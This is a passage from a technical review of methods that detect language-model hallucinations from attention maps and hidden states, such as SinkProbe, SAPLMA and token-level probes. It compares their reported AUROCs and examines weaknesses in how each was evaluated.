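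The link between self-attention and hallucination may depend on the model. Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues (2026) compared hallucinated and correct answers head by head in *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs*. In Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B, most heads showed more self-attention when the answer was hallucinated, especially in later layers. In Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, most heads showed the reverse, though less clearly, and attention was more spread out. A fixed rule could therefore work on one model and fail on another, while a trained classifier can learn the direction from its labels. This may partly explain why training helped in tests by Binkowski and colleagues, where the untrained diagonal score had AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.77 and a classifier trained on the same diagonal weights had 0.72 to 0.86.

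The spectral detectors treat the attention map as a network in which tokens are points and attention weights are links. Such a network can be described by a matrix called the Laplacian, which here is a diagonal matrix of each token's average incoming attention, minus the attention map. A Laplacian's eigenvalues describe how well a network is connected, and researchers hoped they would reveal places where information fails to get through. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (2025), an earlier paper led by Binkowski, trained a classifier on the largest eigenvalues from every head. On six question sets with Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier's AUROC was at least 0.78, compared with at most 0.67 for LLM-Check's untrained score.

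Jalilifard and colleagues object that this work doesn't show how the eigenvalues differ between hallucinated and correct answers, and that its best results used 100 eigenvalues per head, more than short answers can provide. Their classifier uses how spread out attention is in each head and a few percentiles of how broadly tokens share it. It outperformed the eigenvalues in 15 of 16 settings, with AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.85. They acknowledge that their features can't distinguish a failure to use the context from a lack of knowledge or from harmless attention sinks.

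Topological divergence measures how loosely the answer is connected to the prompt. The distance between two tokens is 1 minus the attention weight between them, so strong attention means a short distance. The method treats the whole prompt as one point and finds the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every answer token to it, directly or through other answer tokens. A higher total means a looser connection. In map A, both answer tokens link directly to the prompt, at distances of 0.3 and 0.4, for a total of 0.7. In map B, token 2 links to the prompt at 0.8 and token 3 links to token 2 at 0.8, for a total of 1.6. The original detector, TOHA, was designed for answers based on retrieved documents.

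Voronkova, Trofimov and colleagues (2026), in *CodeTD*, applied the idea to code, where running the program on test cases can settle whether it is right. They count any code that fails as a hallucination, which is broader than the usual meaning. For code written by DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, their classifier had an AUROC of 0.86 on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and 0.69 on the harder BigCodeBench. Laplacian eigenvalues scored 0.82 and 0.65, and code length alone scored 0.59 and 0.55. They interpret a low divergence as a sign that the code has drifted away from the prompt, although by their own definition a high divergence should mean that. The classifier can work without this being resolved, but a person would need to know which interpretation is right to use the score as an explanation.

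In a side experiment, they fed finished programs to models that hadn't written them and computed the features from those models' attention maps. Magicoder-S-DS-6.7B's maps gave the best detection for most of the models that wrote the code. So at least part of the signal reflects how well a program fits its prompt when some model reads the two together, and it may not come from an error inside the model that wrote the program.

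### SinkProbe

Binkowski and colleagues propose that several of these detectors work because they respond to attention sinks. Their own detector, SinkProbe, uses sink scores directly. With tokens numbered from 1 to $T$, the sink score of token $i$ in one head is the average weight it receives from itself and every later token:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{T-i+1}\sum_{u=i}^{T} a_{ui}.$$

In map A, token 1 receives 1, 0.7 and 0.6, so its score is about 0.77. Token 2 receives 0.3 and 0.1, for a score of 0.20. SinkProbe sorts the scores in each head and keeps only the largest $k$, without recording which tokens they belong to. Llama 3.2 3B has 672 heads, so keeping ten scores per head gives 6,720 numbers for each answer. A logistic regression then learns from labelled answers which combinations of these numbers are associated with hallucinations.

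The link to the spectral detector follows from a simple property of attention maps. A token can't attend to later tokens, so every entry above the diagonal is zero. The Laplacian has zeros there too, and the eigenvalues of such a triangular matrix are just the numbers on its diagonal. Each of these is the average attention the token receives, which is its sink score, minus the attention it gives to itself:

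$$\lambda_i = s_i - a_{ii}.$$

For token 2 in map A, this gives 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10, as in the table. So the spectral detector measures a token's sink score minus its self-attention, although its designers meant it to detect bottlenecks.

The links to the other detectors are looser. Binkowski and colleagues relate sinks to LLM-Check and Lookback Lens on the grounds that more attention on a sink leaves less for the diagonal and the rest of the text. They acknowledge that no algebraic identity connects sink scores with lookback ratios. For topological divergence, they argue that sinks are likely to be in the tree because sinks are close to many tokens.

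They compared the detectors on four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters and seven datasets, which cover trivia, questions about passages, and mathematics. A language model judged the answers, with some manual checks, and the classifiers were tested on answers held out from training. The AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on four of the datasets were:

| Detector | HaluEvalQA | NQ-Open | SQuADv2 | UMWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
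| Diagonal score, untrained | 0.770 | 0.677 | 0.656 | 0.722 |
| Diagonal weights, trained | 0.849 | 0.759 | 0.752 | 0.825 |
| Lookback ratios | 0.879 | 0.776 | 0.776 | 0.838 |
| Laplacian eigenvalues | 0.878 | 0.787 | 0.785 | 0.834 |
| Topological divergence | 0.881 | 0.772 | 0.787 | 0.809 |
| SinkProbe | 0.890 | 0.789 | 0.798 | 0.879 |

Across all 28 pairs of model and dataset, SinkProbe scored between about 0.76 and 0.90 and came first in 23. Most of the wins are small. In the table, it leads by 0.002 on NQ-Open, where the standard deviation between test splits is 0.026. Its lead on UMWP, a set of maths word problems, is one of the few that clearly exceed this variation. With Llama 3.2 3B, however, SinkProbe scored 0.757 on UMWP, while the trained diagonal weights scored 0.809. The evidence that trained classifiers can extract a moderately good signal from attention maps is much stronger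 than the evidence for any particular method.

A sparse version of the probe, which drops features that add little, kept between 1% and 4% of the sink scores. The largest score in a head nearly always belongs to a token in the prompt, typically the start marker. Lower-ranked scores more often belong to tokens in the answer, and detection improved noticeably when $k$ rose from 2 to 5. Binkowski and colleagues interpret this as attention collapsing onto a few tokens in the answer. Some of it may instead result from how the scores are averaged. The last token receives attention only from itself, so its sink score is just its self-attention, and scores near the end are averages over very few tokens. In map B, the final token has the highest score, 0.70, even though no other token attends to it.

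The evidence that SinkProbe relies on sinks with large value vectors is also indirect. For Llama 3.2 3B, Binkowski and colleagues plotted how much the probe relies on each layer alongside how much the size of the attention output differs between hallucinated and non-hallucinated answers. On two datasets, both curves peak in the middle layers but diverge in some others. They call sink scores a correlational signal and suggest changing how sinks form, for example by removing heads, to test whether hallucinations become rarer.

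### How finely attention locates an error

A score for a whole answer gives a warning but doesn't tell the user which word to distrust. van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, tried to go from answers to words. His measure is how far a head's attention is from being spread evenly over the $T$ tokens available:

$$D = \log T - H, \qquad H = -\sum_{j} a_j \log a_j.$$

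$D$ is zero if a head gives four tokens equal weights of 0.25, and about 0.45 if the weights are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. For each head, van Dijk averages $D$ over the tokens of the answer, then trains a sparse logistic regression on these averages. AUROCs ranged from 0.77 to 0.95 across four datasets and three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters. The scores of about 0.9 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, come from a multiple-choice version in which the model only has to write a letter.

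For the word-level analysis, Van Dijk computed $D$ for 1,445 words that a model wrote in answer to trivia questions, and looked at the top 1%. About 73% of those words were named entities and none were punctuation or common function words, which he takes as evidence that the signal is concentrated on factual words. But 67% of all the words (961 of 1,445) were named entities. The top 1% is only about 15 words, so it contained about 11 named entities, where chance would give about 10. The result also doesn't show whether these words were wrong. Van Dijk lists flagging specific parts of an answer as future work.

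He also tested simpler explanations. Answer length predicted correct answers with an AUROC of 0.36, which he counts as a weak reverse correlation. This means longer answers were more likely to be wrong, and length predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.64. His attention measure reached 0.84 on the same model and dataset, so length can't account for all of that result, but it may account for some. When he measured attention over the prompt alone, before any answer existed, he found a weaker signal.

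Models that describe images offer a better test of whether a detector can locate hallucinations, because a program can check each object they mention against a list of what is in the picture. In *HALMES*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B describe 5,000 photographs. For the tokens before each object noun, they recorded how much attention went to the image in every layer and head, how much went to the prompt and to the text so far, and how widely it was spread. A small network then used these features to predict whether the coming noun would name something that isn't in the picture. Its AUROC was about 0.91 on both models. On Qwen3-VL-8B, it caught 86% of the hallucinated nouns and wrongly flagged 13% of the correct ones.

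This warning comes shortly before the error and is much finer-grained than a score for the whole answer. The differences between hallucinated and sound cases grew as the noun approached. However, the result may look better than it should because Hu and colleagues dropped every sound noun that came after the first hallucinated one in a description, as they considered the later text contaminated. The remaining sound nouns therefore tend to come from earlier in a description or from descriptions with no errors. Attention to the image and to earlier text changes as a description gets longer, so the network could have learned something about position.

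Hu and colleagues applied a correction called contrastive decoding only when the detector gave a warning. This method compares the model's predictions for the real image with its predictions under a distorted input, and favours words that depend on the real image. The detector switched the correction on at about 70% of steps, so it did not locate errors very precisely, but the timing still seems to matter. On 100 photographs, 12.3% of the objects mentioned were hallucinated when the detector controlled the correction, compared with 13.1% when the correction was always on and 14.6% when it was on at a random 70% of steps.

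### Signals that point in opposite directions

Hu and colleagues found that, in the early layers, attention to the image was lower before the model named a hallucinated object than before it named a real one, but in the middle and deep layers it was higher. The opposite would be expected in those later layers if hallucinations came from too little attention to the evidence.

Cao, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *When Looking Is Not Enough*, followed one such error through the layers of LLaVA-1.5, another image-and-text model. They asked it whether a cricket bat was under the batter's body. It wasn't, but the model answered "Yes" with a probability of 0.58. They converted the hidden state at each layer into word probabilities to see which answer was ahead, and "Yes" took the lead well before the final layer. Attention to the image was high in the early and middle layers, while the wrong answer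 was forming, and peaked at the layer that produced it.

Cao and colleagues propose that the pattern of attention across the image is more informative than the total. They arrange the attention weights in a grid that matches the image and measure how sharply neighbouring weights differ. Their measure is also called Laplacian, but it is an image-processing filter unrelated to the eigenvalues above. In the cricket example, attention was most uneven at the layer where "Yes" began to rise. It was smoothest at a later layer, the only one where the correct "No" was ahead.

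They then looked at questions from the MME benchmark that the model had answered wrongly. The layer with the most attention to the image favoured the correct answer in 7.7% of cases, and the layer with the smoothest attention did so in 43%. The first figure is good evidence against treating attention to the image as a sign of accuracy. The second is below the 50% expected from guessing, since MME asks yes-or-no questions. It still suggests that some layers favour the right answer when the model's final answer is wrong, but choosing the smoothest layer isn't a reliable way to find that answer.

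Researchers also disagree about whether attention becomes more or less concentrated when a model hallucinates. Van Dijk found more cases of extremely concentrated attention in wrong answers. Hu and colleagues found attention more spread out before hallucinated objects. Jalilifard and colleagues found it more spread out in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, but hardly different in Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B. These studies differ in their models, tasks and measures, so none refutes the others. But someone looking at a single attention map couldn't tell from these results whether concentrated attention is a sign of a correct answer or a hallucination.

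### Contextual and factual hallucinations

Hajji and colleagues tested whether attention works better on contextual hallucinations than on factual ones. They modified a method called RAUQ, which needs no trained classifier. RAUQ starts from an observation that certain heads attend less to the previous token when the model is going wrong. It gives each token a confidence

$$c_t = \alpha\, p_t + (1-\alpha)\, a_t\, c_{t-1},$$

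where $p_t$ is the probability the model gave the token, $a_t$ is the attention weight to the previous token and $\alpha$ sets the balance. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.3, $p_t$ is 0.9 and the previous confidence was 0.8. An attention weight of 0.5 gives a confidence of 0.55, and a weight of 0.1 gives about 0.33. The average surprise over these confidences, in the layer where it is highest, is the score for the answer. Hajji and colleagues replaced $a_t$ with the average attention to all tokens of the input, or to all earlier tokens.

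They ran six models on two groups of questions. For factual hallucinations they used questions drawn from Wikipedia and requests for details about things that don't exist. For contextual ones they used passages that don't contain the answer, contradict well-known facts or contradict themselves. Semantic entropy did best on the factual group, and the attention methods that average over the input or over all tokens did best on the contextual group. The clearest numbers are for Qwen-2.5-7B on passages that contradict themselves:

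| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.469 |
| Perplexity (token probabilities alone) | 0.504 |
| RAUQ, attention to the previous token | 0.709 |
| RAUQ, attention to the input | 0.722 |
| RAUQ, attention to all earlier tokens | 0.722 |

Semantic entropy is no better than guessing here, probably because the wrong answers hardly vary. But the table doesn't show that attention to the source causes the improvement. The original RAUQ, whose attention term covers only the previous token, already does nearly as well. The average attention weight per token on a 200-token input can't exceed 1/200, so in the example above the attention term would add less than 0.003 to a confidence of 0.27. Hajji and colleagues cite such low values to explain why their last two variants score almost the same. Perplexity uses the same token probabilities and performs poorly, so it is unclear where the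 gain comes from.

Hajji and colleagues also pool all the datasets before computing their combined AUROC scores. This is a weakness because a method gains from telling an easy dataset apart from a hard one. With Mistral 7B, questions that the passage can't answer get higher uncertainty than answerable ones when all the datasets are on one scale. The researchers note that the signal is harder to distinguish within the dataset with the unanswerable questions.

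Results from trained detectors don't support a neat division either. In the comparison by Binkowski and colleagues, lookback ratios had AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.78 on SQuADv2, where the model answers from a passage, and 0.81 to 0.87 on TriviaQA, where it answers from memory. The ratios were designed to detect neglect of a source text, yet they did better on the dataset without one. The datasets differ in many ways, so this doesn't mean that attention is better suited to factual errors. But because the ratios can do well without a source text, a good score for Lookback Lens is weak evidence that the detector is measuring use of the source.

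### Moving to a new model

All the trained detectors above need labelled answers from the model they monitor. New models appear every few weeks, so a detector that transferred to them without new labels would save a lot of work. Chuang and colleagues took a first step by moving their detector from LLaMA-2-7B to LLaMA-2-13B. The larger model has more attention heads (1,600), so they fitted a linear map from its lookback ratios to those of the smaller one. On marked spans from question answering, the transferred detector reached an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.93 for one trained on the larger model. When the task changed as well, its AUROC was 0.74 to 0.78.

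That was a fairly easy test. The two models are from the same family, and fitting the map required running both on the same examples. The test was also teacher-forced, meaning that the larger model read answers already written by the smaller one instead of writing its own.

*LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) shows why unrelated models are harder. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers of 32 heads, so each head can be paired with the head in the same position in the other model. For the same hallucinated token, the lookback ratios of the paired heads had a correlation of 0.04. In layer 30, head 13, the ratio was close to its maximum in Llama and close to zero in Mistral. There is no reason to expect a match, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Shuffling the heads and rearranging the output matrix to fit would not change what the layer computes.

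LEMON is a neural network designed to give the same score however the heads are ordered. It treats the text as a graph with attention weights on the links, and it also reads the probability the model gave each token. Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained it on five models and tested it on a sixth, rotating until each of the six had been the unseen one. The texts were summaries, answers and descriptions based on supplied material, and the task was to pick out hallucinated tokens. Averaged over the unseen models, the AUROCs were:

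| Detector | AUROC on unseen models |
|---|---|
| LEMON, best version | 0.694 |
| Token probability | 0.598 |
| Lookback Lens after matching up heads | 0.571 |
| Lookback Lens | 0.515 |
| Hidden-state probe | 0.514 |

Lookback Lens and the hidden-state probe do little better than guessing, and worse than token probability. LEMON does transfer, but its AUROC of 0.69 is far below what detectors reach on the model they were trained on. Some of its performance comes from token probabilities. A version without the attention graph had an AUROC of 0.645, and one without the probabilities had 0.656.

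Bar-Shalom and colleagues also tested the trained detectors on ten more models, which had to answer questions from memory. The detectors had been trained only on answers based on supplied texts, but their average AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.54 for token probability. Results varied widely across models. LEMON scored 0.79 on the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 but 0.55 on Phi-4-mini, where token probability scored 0.60. The figures for individual models are rough because each model contributed at most 100 test answers.

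## Detectors that read hidden states while the answer is written

An attention map shows where each head gathers information, but not what the feed-forward blocks add. A hidden state combines the outputs of attention and feed-forward blocks, so a probe that reads it might catch factual hallucinations that attention maps miss. Anyone building such a probe has to choose the token and layer to read, the source of the labels and the type of classifier.

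### SAPLMA and true-false sentences

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a probe called SAPLMA to tell true sentences from false ones. They made most of the sentences from tables of facts about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals and companies. For example, one row gives the true sentence "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and swapping in a value from another row gives the false sentence "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". A set of general scientific facts brought the total to 6,084 sentences.

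Azaria and Mitchell had a language model read sentences and recorded the hidden state of each sentence's final word at five layers. For each layer, they trained a small neural network to predict from this hidden state whether the sentence was true. They tested each network on a topic missing from its training data, so it had to rely on something that true sentences share across topics.

With Llama-2-7B, the classifier did best at the 16th of 32 layers, where it labelled 83% of sentences correctly on average. Guessing would give about 50%. Accuracy ranged from 69% for chemical elements to 92% for cities. With the older OPT-6.7B, the average at the best layer was 71%. OPT-6.7B itself was right only 54% of the time when shown a few labelled examples and asked directly. The same kind of classifier trained on BERT's representations also scored 54%, which suggests that the wording of a sentence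 reveals little about whether it is true.

But the models in these tests only read the sentences, and many of the false ones contain errors that a model might never make. Azaria and Mitchell therefore had OPT-6.7B write 245 statements, which three people checked. The classifier's accuracy on these was at most 64%, with an AUROC of 0.76. It labelled about 70% of them true, although fewer than half were. A stricter threshold raised accuracy to 71%. The best layer moved from the 20th to the 28th, which Azaria and Mitchell couldn't explain. GPT-4 labelled 84% of the statements correctly when asked whether they were true.

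According to Azaria and Mitchell, one reason a model may write a statement that its own hidden states mark as false is that it writes one word at a time and can't go back. Their example is the false sentence "Tiztoutine is a town in Africa located in the republic of Niger." Tiztoutine is in Morocco, which is a kingdom, so once the model has written "the republic of", no correct country can follow. The error began before the false name, but SAPLMA would score the sentence only at its last word.

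### Scoring every token

A single score for a sentence can't show which word is wrong. CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2024), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, trained probes on marked spans of text in three tasks where a model writes from a source. The probes reached 95% of their best performance as early as layer 4, but they transferred poorly from one task to another, and from errors people had edited into a text to errors a model had made.

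The probes of Obeso and colleagues look for factual hallucinations in long answers, where true and invented details are mixed together. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The model answers prompts that invite detail, such as requests for a biography, the background of a court case or a discussion with references. Most of the prompts are new, and each ends with a request for as many specific names, dates and numbers as possible.
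2. Claude 4 Sonnet, a language model with web search, picks out the names, dates, citations and similar items in the answer. It looks each one up and marks it as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. Items it can't verify also count as hallucinated.
3. Every token in an item takes that item's label.
4. The probe reads each token's hidden state about 95% of the way up the network (layer 76 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B) and learns to predict the label.

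The second step mixes false details with true ones that are hard to find online, so the probe may partly learn to recognize obscure material. The third step labels too many tokens. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final "02" is wrong, but all the tokens get the label "hallucinated". Obeso and colleagues deal with this in the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. Leaving out the tokens between items and some weighting factors, the loss for one item $s$ with label $y$ and token scores $p_i$ is

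$$L_s = (1-\omega)\sum_{i \in s} \ell(y, p_i) + \omega\, \ell\big(y, \max_{i \in s} p_i\big),$$

where $\ell$ is $-\log p$ for a hallucinated item and $-\log(1-p)$ for a supported one. Suppose the three tokens of a false date score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The sum over tokens is about 4.0, a heavy penalty for the two low scores. The second term looks only at the highest score and is about 0.1. If the date were correct, the second term would be 2.3. Training raises $\omega$ from 0 to 1, so by the end one high score is enough in a false item, while every score has to be low in a true one.

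They trained two versions. The linear probe leaves the language model unchanged. The LoRA probe also trains "low-rank adapters", small additions to the model's own weights that make the hidden states easier for the probe to read. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B:

| Method | LongFact (long answers) | HealthBench (medical) | TriviaQA (short answers) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.706 | 0.645 | 0.812 | 0.780 |
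| Entropy of the next token | 0.712 | 0.647 | 0.842 | 0.689 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.714 | 0.604 | 0.810 | 0.793 |
| Linear probe | 0.867 | 0.873 | 0.948 | 0.864 |
| LoRA probe | 0.905 | 0.906 | 0.983 | 0.875 |

The probes' lead on long answers is large, and it holds on HealthBench, which they were not trained on. But the probes read each item itself, while semantic entropy measured uncertainty before the item appeared. To compute semantic entropy, Obeso and colleagues cut each answer off just before an item and sampled ten continuations.

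On short answers, the advantage depends on the model. With Llama-3.1-8B, next-token entropy reached 0.938 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.918 for the linear probe. The TriviaQA test included only questions that the model got right in all five attempts or in none. This excludes the questions it sometimes gets right, which are probably the hardest to classify.

The MATH result is surprising because the probes were not trained on labelled mathematics, and solutions contain few names or dates to invent. Obeso and colleagues suggest that the probes may have learned a broader signal of correctness. Since MATH has no marked items, each solution's score is the highest score of any of its tokens. A longer solution has more chances of a high score, so length may account for part of the result.

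Short answers take much less work to label than long ones, but they made poorer training data. On long answers, probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long ones. On short answers, probes trained on long ones lost less than 0.05 by the same comparison. The probes also worked on text their model hadn't written. When the model read another model's answers, the probe's AUROC usually dropped by only 0.02 to 0.04, so much of the signal doesn't depend on the model having written the text.

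Obeso and colleagues also quoted a sentence from an answer after the model had written it and asked the model whether the sentence contained a hallucination. This gave AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.89 on short answers but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long ones, and fine-tuning the models for the task barely helped. The models' hidden states therefore contain information about errors that their replies don't reliably reveal.

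The method uses little computation, which matters most for very large models. In *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, Han, Band and colleagues (2025) tested probes on models with up to 405 billion parameters. The probes needed up to 100 times less computation than repeated sampling.

LoRA probes have a different drawback because their adapters change what the model writes. When trained without a penalty for this, the adapted Llama-3.1-8B won only 36% of comparisons with the original, as judged by GPT-4.1, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 70.9% to 63.4%. Penalizing departures from the original model's word probabilities fixed this almost completely. The adapted model then won 53% of comparisons and scored 71.2% on MMLU, while the probe's AUROC fell from 0.894 to 0.890.

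### When the flag arrives

A language model computes a token's own hidden state only after choosing that token. For example, it picks "Zurich" using the hidden state of the word before it, then runs "Zurich" through the network to predict what comes next. The probe reads the hidden state during that pass. Obeso and colleagues' probes therefore flag a false word only after the model has chosen it, and they may flag a name or date of several tokens only at the last token. Software could still withhold the word from the user.

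*Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026) measured how quickly another detector that combines hidden states from several layers responds to a factual error. The detector's risk score crossed the alarm threshold within about 1.2 tokens of the start of the error. About 72% of the tokens it flagged were in hallucinated items, and it flagged 68% of all tokens in such items.

Some signals build up more slowly. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) lined up 1,136 hallucinated spans by their first token. The model's entropy jumped from 1.18 to 1.66 at that token. The detector, which combines entropy with comparisons between the answer and its source, gave an average hallucination probability of 0.45 just before the span and reached 0.65 only by the 20th token. The value before the span may not be a forecast, because the detector is a BiGRU, a network that reads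 text in both directions and can use later words.

### How precisely the flag locates an error

Obeso and colleagues' scores can be displayed as highlights on individual words, but their AUROCs measure an easier task than finding errors in unmarked text. The annotations mark where each item starts and ends, and the item's score is the highest among its tokens. The AUROCs therefore show how well a probe separates true items from false ones that the annotations have already located. False alarms on words between items don't count. Lookback Lens had the same advantage when it was tested on marked spans.

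Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) use two probes on Gemma-3-12B in *Features as Rewards*. The first predicts at each token whether it belongs to the same factual claim as the token before. The second reads the hidden states across a whole claim and estimates the chance that it is hallucinated. They found that separating these tasks was critical for a reliable detector, but it also means the detector can't score a claim until the claim is complete.

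Some errors have no single false word. In an example from Obeso and colleagues, a model writes that an agreement failed in the U.S. Senate because Senator Henry Jackson opposed it. The Senate and the senator are real, so any error would lie in the relationship between them. The researchers' labelling system sometimes handles such cases by marking the whole phrase. Half of the items it marks are five tokens or shorter, but a tenth are longer than about 13. The method doesn't directly target faulty reasoning or contextual hallucinations.

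### Acting on a flag

A detector that works during writing can stop an answer before the user receives it. Obeso and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA by replacing an answer with "I don't know" whenever the probe scored a token above 0.5. Without the probe, Llama-3.3-70B attempted 76.1% of the questions and got 27.9% of those right. With it, the model attempted 19.1% and got 50.4% of those right. Per 100 questions, right answers fell from about 21 to about 10, and wrong answers fell from about 55 to about 9.

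Obeso and colleagues consider this trade-off impractical for ordinary use. On LongFact, the LoRA probe for the same model catches 72% of hallucinated items at a threshold that also flags 10% of correct ones. If 20 of the 100 names and dates in an answer were invented, it would flag about 14 of them and eight of the correct ones. The researchers attribute this performance partly to errors in the labels.

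Prasad and colleagues use a flag to start a correction. When the second probe fires, the system shows the model the suspect claim again, and the model keeps, retracts or corrects it. Further probes grade the retractions and corrections, and reinforcement learning trains the model to get better grades. With the probes running and the best of 32 attempts chosen each time, the system hallucinated 58% less than the original model. Of those 58 percentage points, 10 came from the model making fewer errors initially, 13 from fixing errors, and 35 from leaving the corrections in the text, where they influenced what the model wrote next. The same monitoring, with corrections left in the text, reduced the original model's hallucinations by around 30% without any retraining.

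### What the signal looks like

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, asked what a probe finds in a hidden state and whether elaborate probes are necessary. They used paired examples, in which a model reads ready-made answers that a dataset labels as factual or hallucinated. This is a teacher-forced test, like SAPLMA's main one. They averaged the hidden states of each group and subtracted one average from the other:

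$$\delta = \mu_{\text{hallucinated}} - \mu_{\text{factual}}.$$

This "mean shift" is a single direction in a space of about 4,000 dimensions. Scoring answers by their position along $\delta$ gave an average AUROC of 0.834 across three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets. When Lee and colleagues removed this direction from the hidden states, the AUROC fell to 0.499, which is about chance. They conclude that the mean shift dominates the signal. But logistic regression on all the dimensions, with a penalty that keeps its weights small, reached 0.952, well above the score from the single direction alone.

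A made-up example with two-number hidden states shows how both results can hold. Two sound answers have the states (−3, −3) and (3, 3), and two hallucinated ones have (−1, −3) and (5, 3). The means of the two pairs are (0, 0) and (2, 0), so they differ only in the first number.

| What the detector reads | Sound answers | Hallucinated answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number (the mean shift) | −3, 3 | −1, 5 | 0.75 |
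| Second number | −3, 3 | −3, 3 | 0.50 |
| First number minus second | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 1.00 |

The second number is useless by itself, but it varies with noise in the first, which might come from the topic of the question, for example. Subtracting it makes the separation perfect. The drop to 0.499 is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. Once the mean shift is removed, the two groups have the same average in every remaining direction, which leaves a linear classifier almost nothing to use. Lee and colleagues estimate that correcting for such correlated variation accounts for about 73% of the gap between 0.834 and 0.952.

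Their evidence that simple probes are enough is stronger. None of twelve more elaborate designs beat the penalized logistic regression, and a small neural network stayed within 0.002 of it in all nine combinations of model and dataset. Averaging probes from the five best layers scored 0.954, only 0.002 above the single best layer, but it removes the need to know that layer in advance. The signal is also spread out within a layer. Recovering 98% of the full score took 200 of the roughly 4,000 numbers in a hidden state, and the 20 most useful numbers changed considerably from one training split to the next. Answer length alone scored no higher than 0.61.

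The direction differs between datasets. The mean shifts from the three datasets had an average cosine similarity of about 0.12, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Lee and colleagues interpret this as a sign that different types of hallucination leave different traces. The difference could also partly reflect how each dataset's creators wrote the false answers. Either way, the direction a probe learns from one dataset may not be present in another.

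Lee and colleagues limit their claims to paired examples, and a small test they report shows why. They took the direction from ready-made TruthfulQA answers and applied it to 817 answers generated by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A probe on the paired examples had reached 0.943, but the direction scored 0.477 on the generated answers, slightly worse than guessing. It was also almost unrelated to the mean shift between the model's own correct and hallucinated answers. A probe trained on ready-made answers may therefore learn little about the errors a model makes itself. Generated answers may still contain a simple signal, since Obeso and colleagues' linear probes work well on them after training on labelled examples of the same kind.

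Simple probes may also be less adequate for scoring individual tokens. In *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, Liang and Wang (2025) compared a linear probe with a small neural network on long answers from Qwen2.5-7B, and report AUROCs of 0.902 for the probe and 0.953 for the network. Lee and colleagues attribute the disagreement with their own result to the difference between scoring tokens in generated text and scoring whole ready-made answers. But Liang and Wang report identical figures for accuracy and AUROC, which suggests a mistake in one of them. At a 10% false alarm rate, the network caught 70% of hallucinated items and the linear probe 69%.

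## Forecasts made before the first word of the answer

Researchers can predict better than chance whether a model's answer will be wrong before it writes the first word. Most of these forecasts have AUROCs between 0.6 and 0.8, and they tend to be most accurate for short answers. Judging the answer after the model has written it is usually more accurate, though in some tests the difference is small.

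A forecast is possible because the hidden state of the last prompt token combines information from the whole question, and the model computes its first word from that state. If the software always picks the most probable token, the question fixes the entire answer, even though the model hasn't computed most of it yet. If the software samples tokens at random, the same question can lead to a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next, so even a perfect forecast can only give a probability.

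### Early forecasts

*On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering* tested several signals available before the first word of the answer in six models, training a small neural network on each signal. The highest AUROC for self-attention was 0.81, from the last layer of Falcon 40B on questions about where people were born. Falcon answered 6% of these questions correctly, and the test set was a fifth of 10,000 questions, so the score depends on only about 120 correct answers. On general trivia, where Falcon got 67% right, the AUROC was 0.71.

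Nearly all answers, right or wrong, began with a line break, so the detector can't have worked just by recognizing the first token. Falcon's birthplace answers were an exception. About 18% of them began with "where", which may have given the detector an easy clue. But the detector also scored 0.81 on OpenLLaMA 13B's birthplace answers, almost all of which began with a line break.

In *Attention Satisfies*, Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023) treated a question as a set of constraints on the answer and measured the model's attention to the words that state them. "Tell me the year the basketball player Kobe Bryant was born in" has one constraint, the player's name. A request for a film that was made by a certain director and won a certain award has two. For each attention head, they recorded the largest attention weight from the last prompt token to any token of the constraint.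 A logistic regression called SAT Probe used these weights to estimate the chance that the answer would meet the constraint.

When a question has two constraints, the predicted chance of a correct answer is the product of the probe's estimates for each. If the probe gives a 0.9 chance that the director will be right and a 0.4 chance that the award will be, that chance is 0.36, and the award is the more likely mistake. The prompts included the opening of the reply, such as "The player was born in", so the next token began the answer.

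To see whether attention was related to accuracy, Yuksekgonul and colleagues sorted 13,631 questions about players' birth years by how much the player's name contributed through attention. This measure includes the value vectors, while SAT Probe uses only the attention weights. Llama-2 13B got 6% right in the lowest fifth and 65% in the highest. Llama-2 70B got 31% and 91%.

Part of this pattern comes from popularity. Llama-2 13B gave the right year for 12% of the least popular players and 97% of the most popular, and the attention weights predicted popularity with a rank correlation of at least 0.65. SAT Probe did better than popularity alone, so it also picked up something else. It was about as accurate as the probability the model gave its finished answer, or slightly less, and combining SAT Probe with that probability usually worked best.

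SAT Probe can also forecast errors before the model has finished processing the question. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues used only the attention weights up to a middle layer, the probe's average performance did not drop for the 7B and 13B models and dropped slightly for the 70B model. Stopping at that layer saved half the computing time on failed questions in most of the datasets. However, the researchers specified which words were the constraints, which a detector for ordinary questions would have to identify itself.

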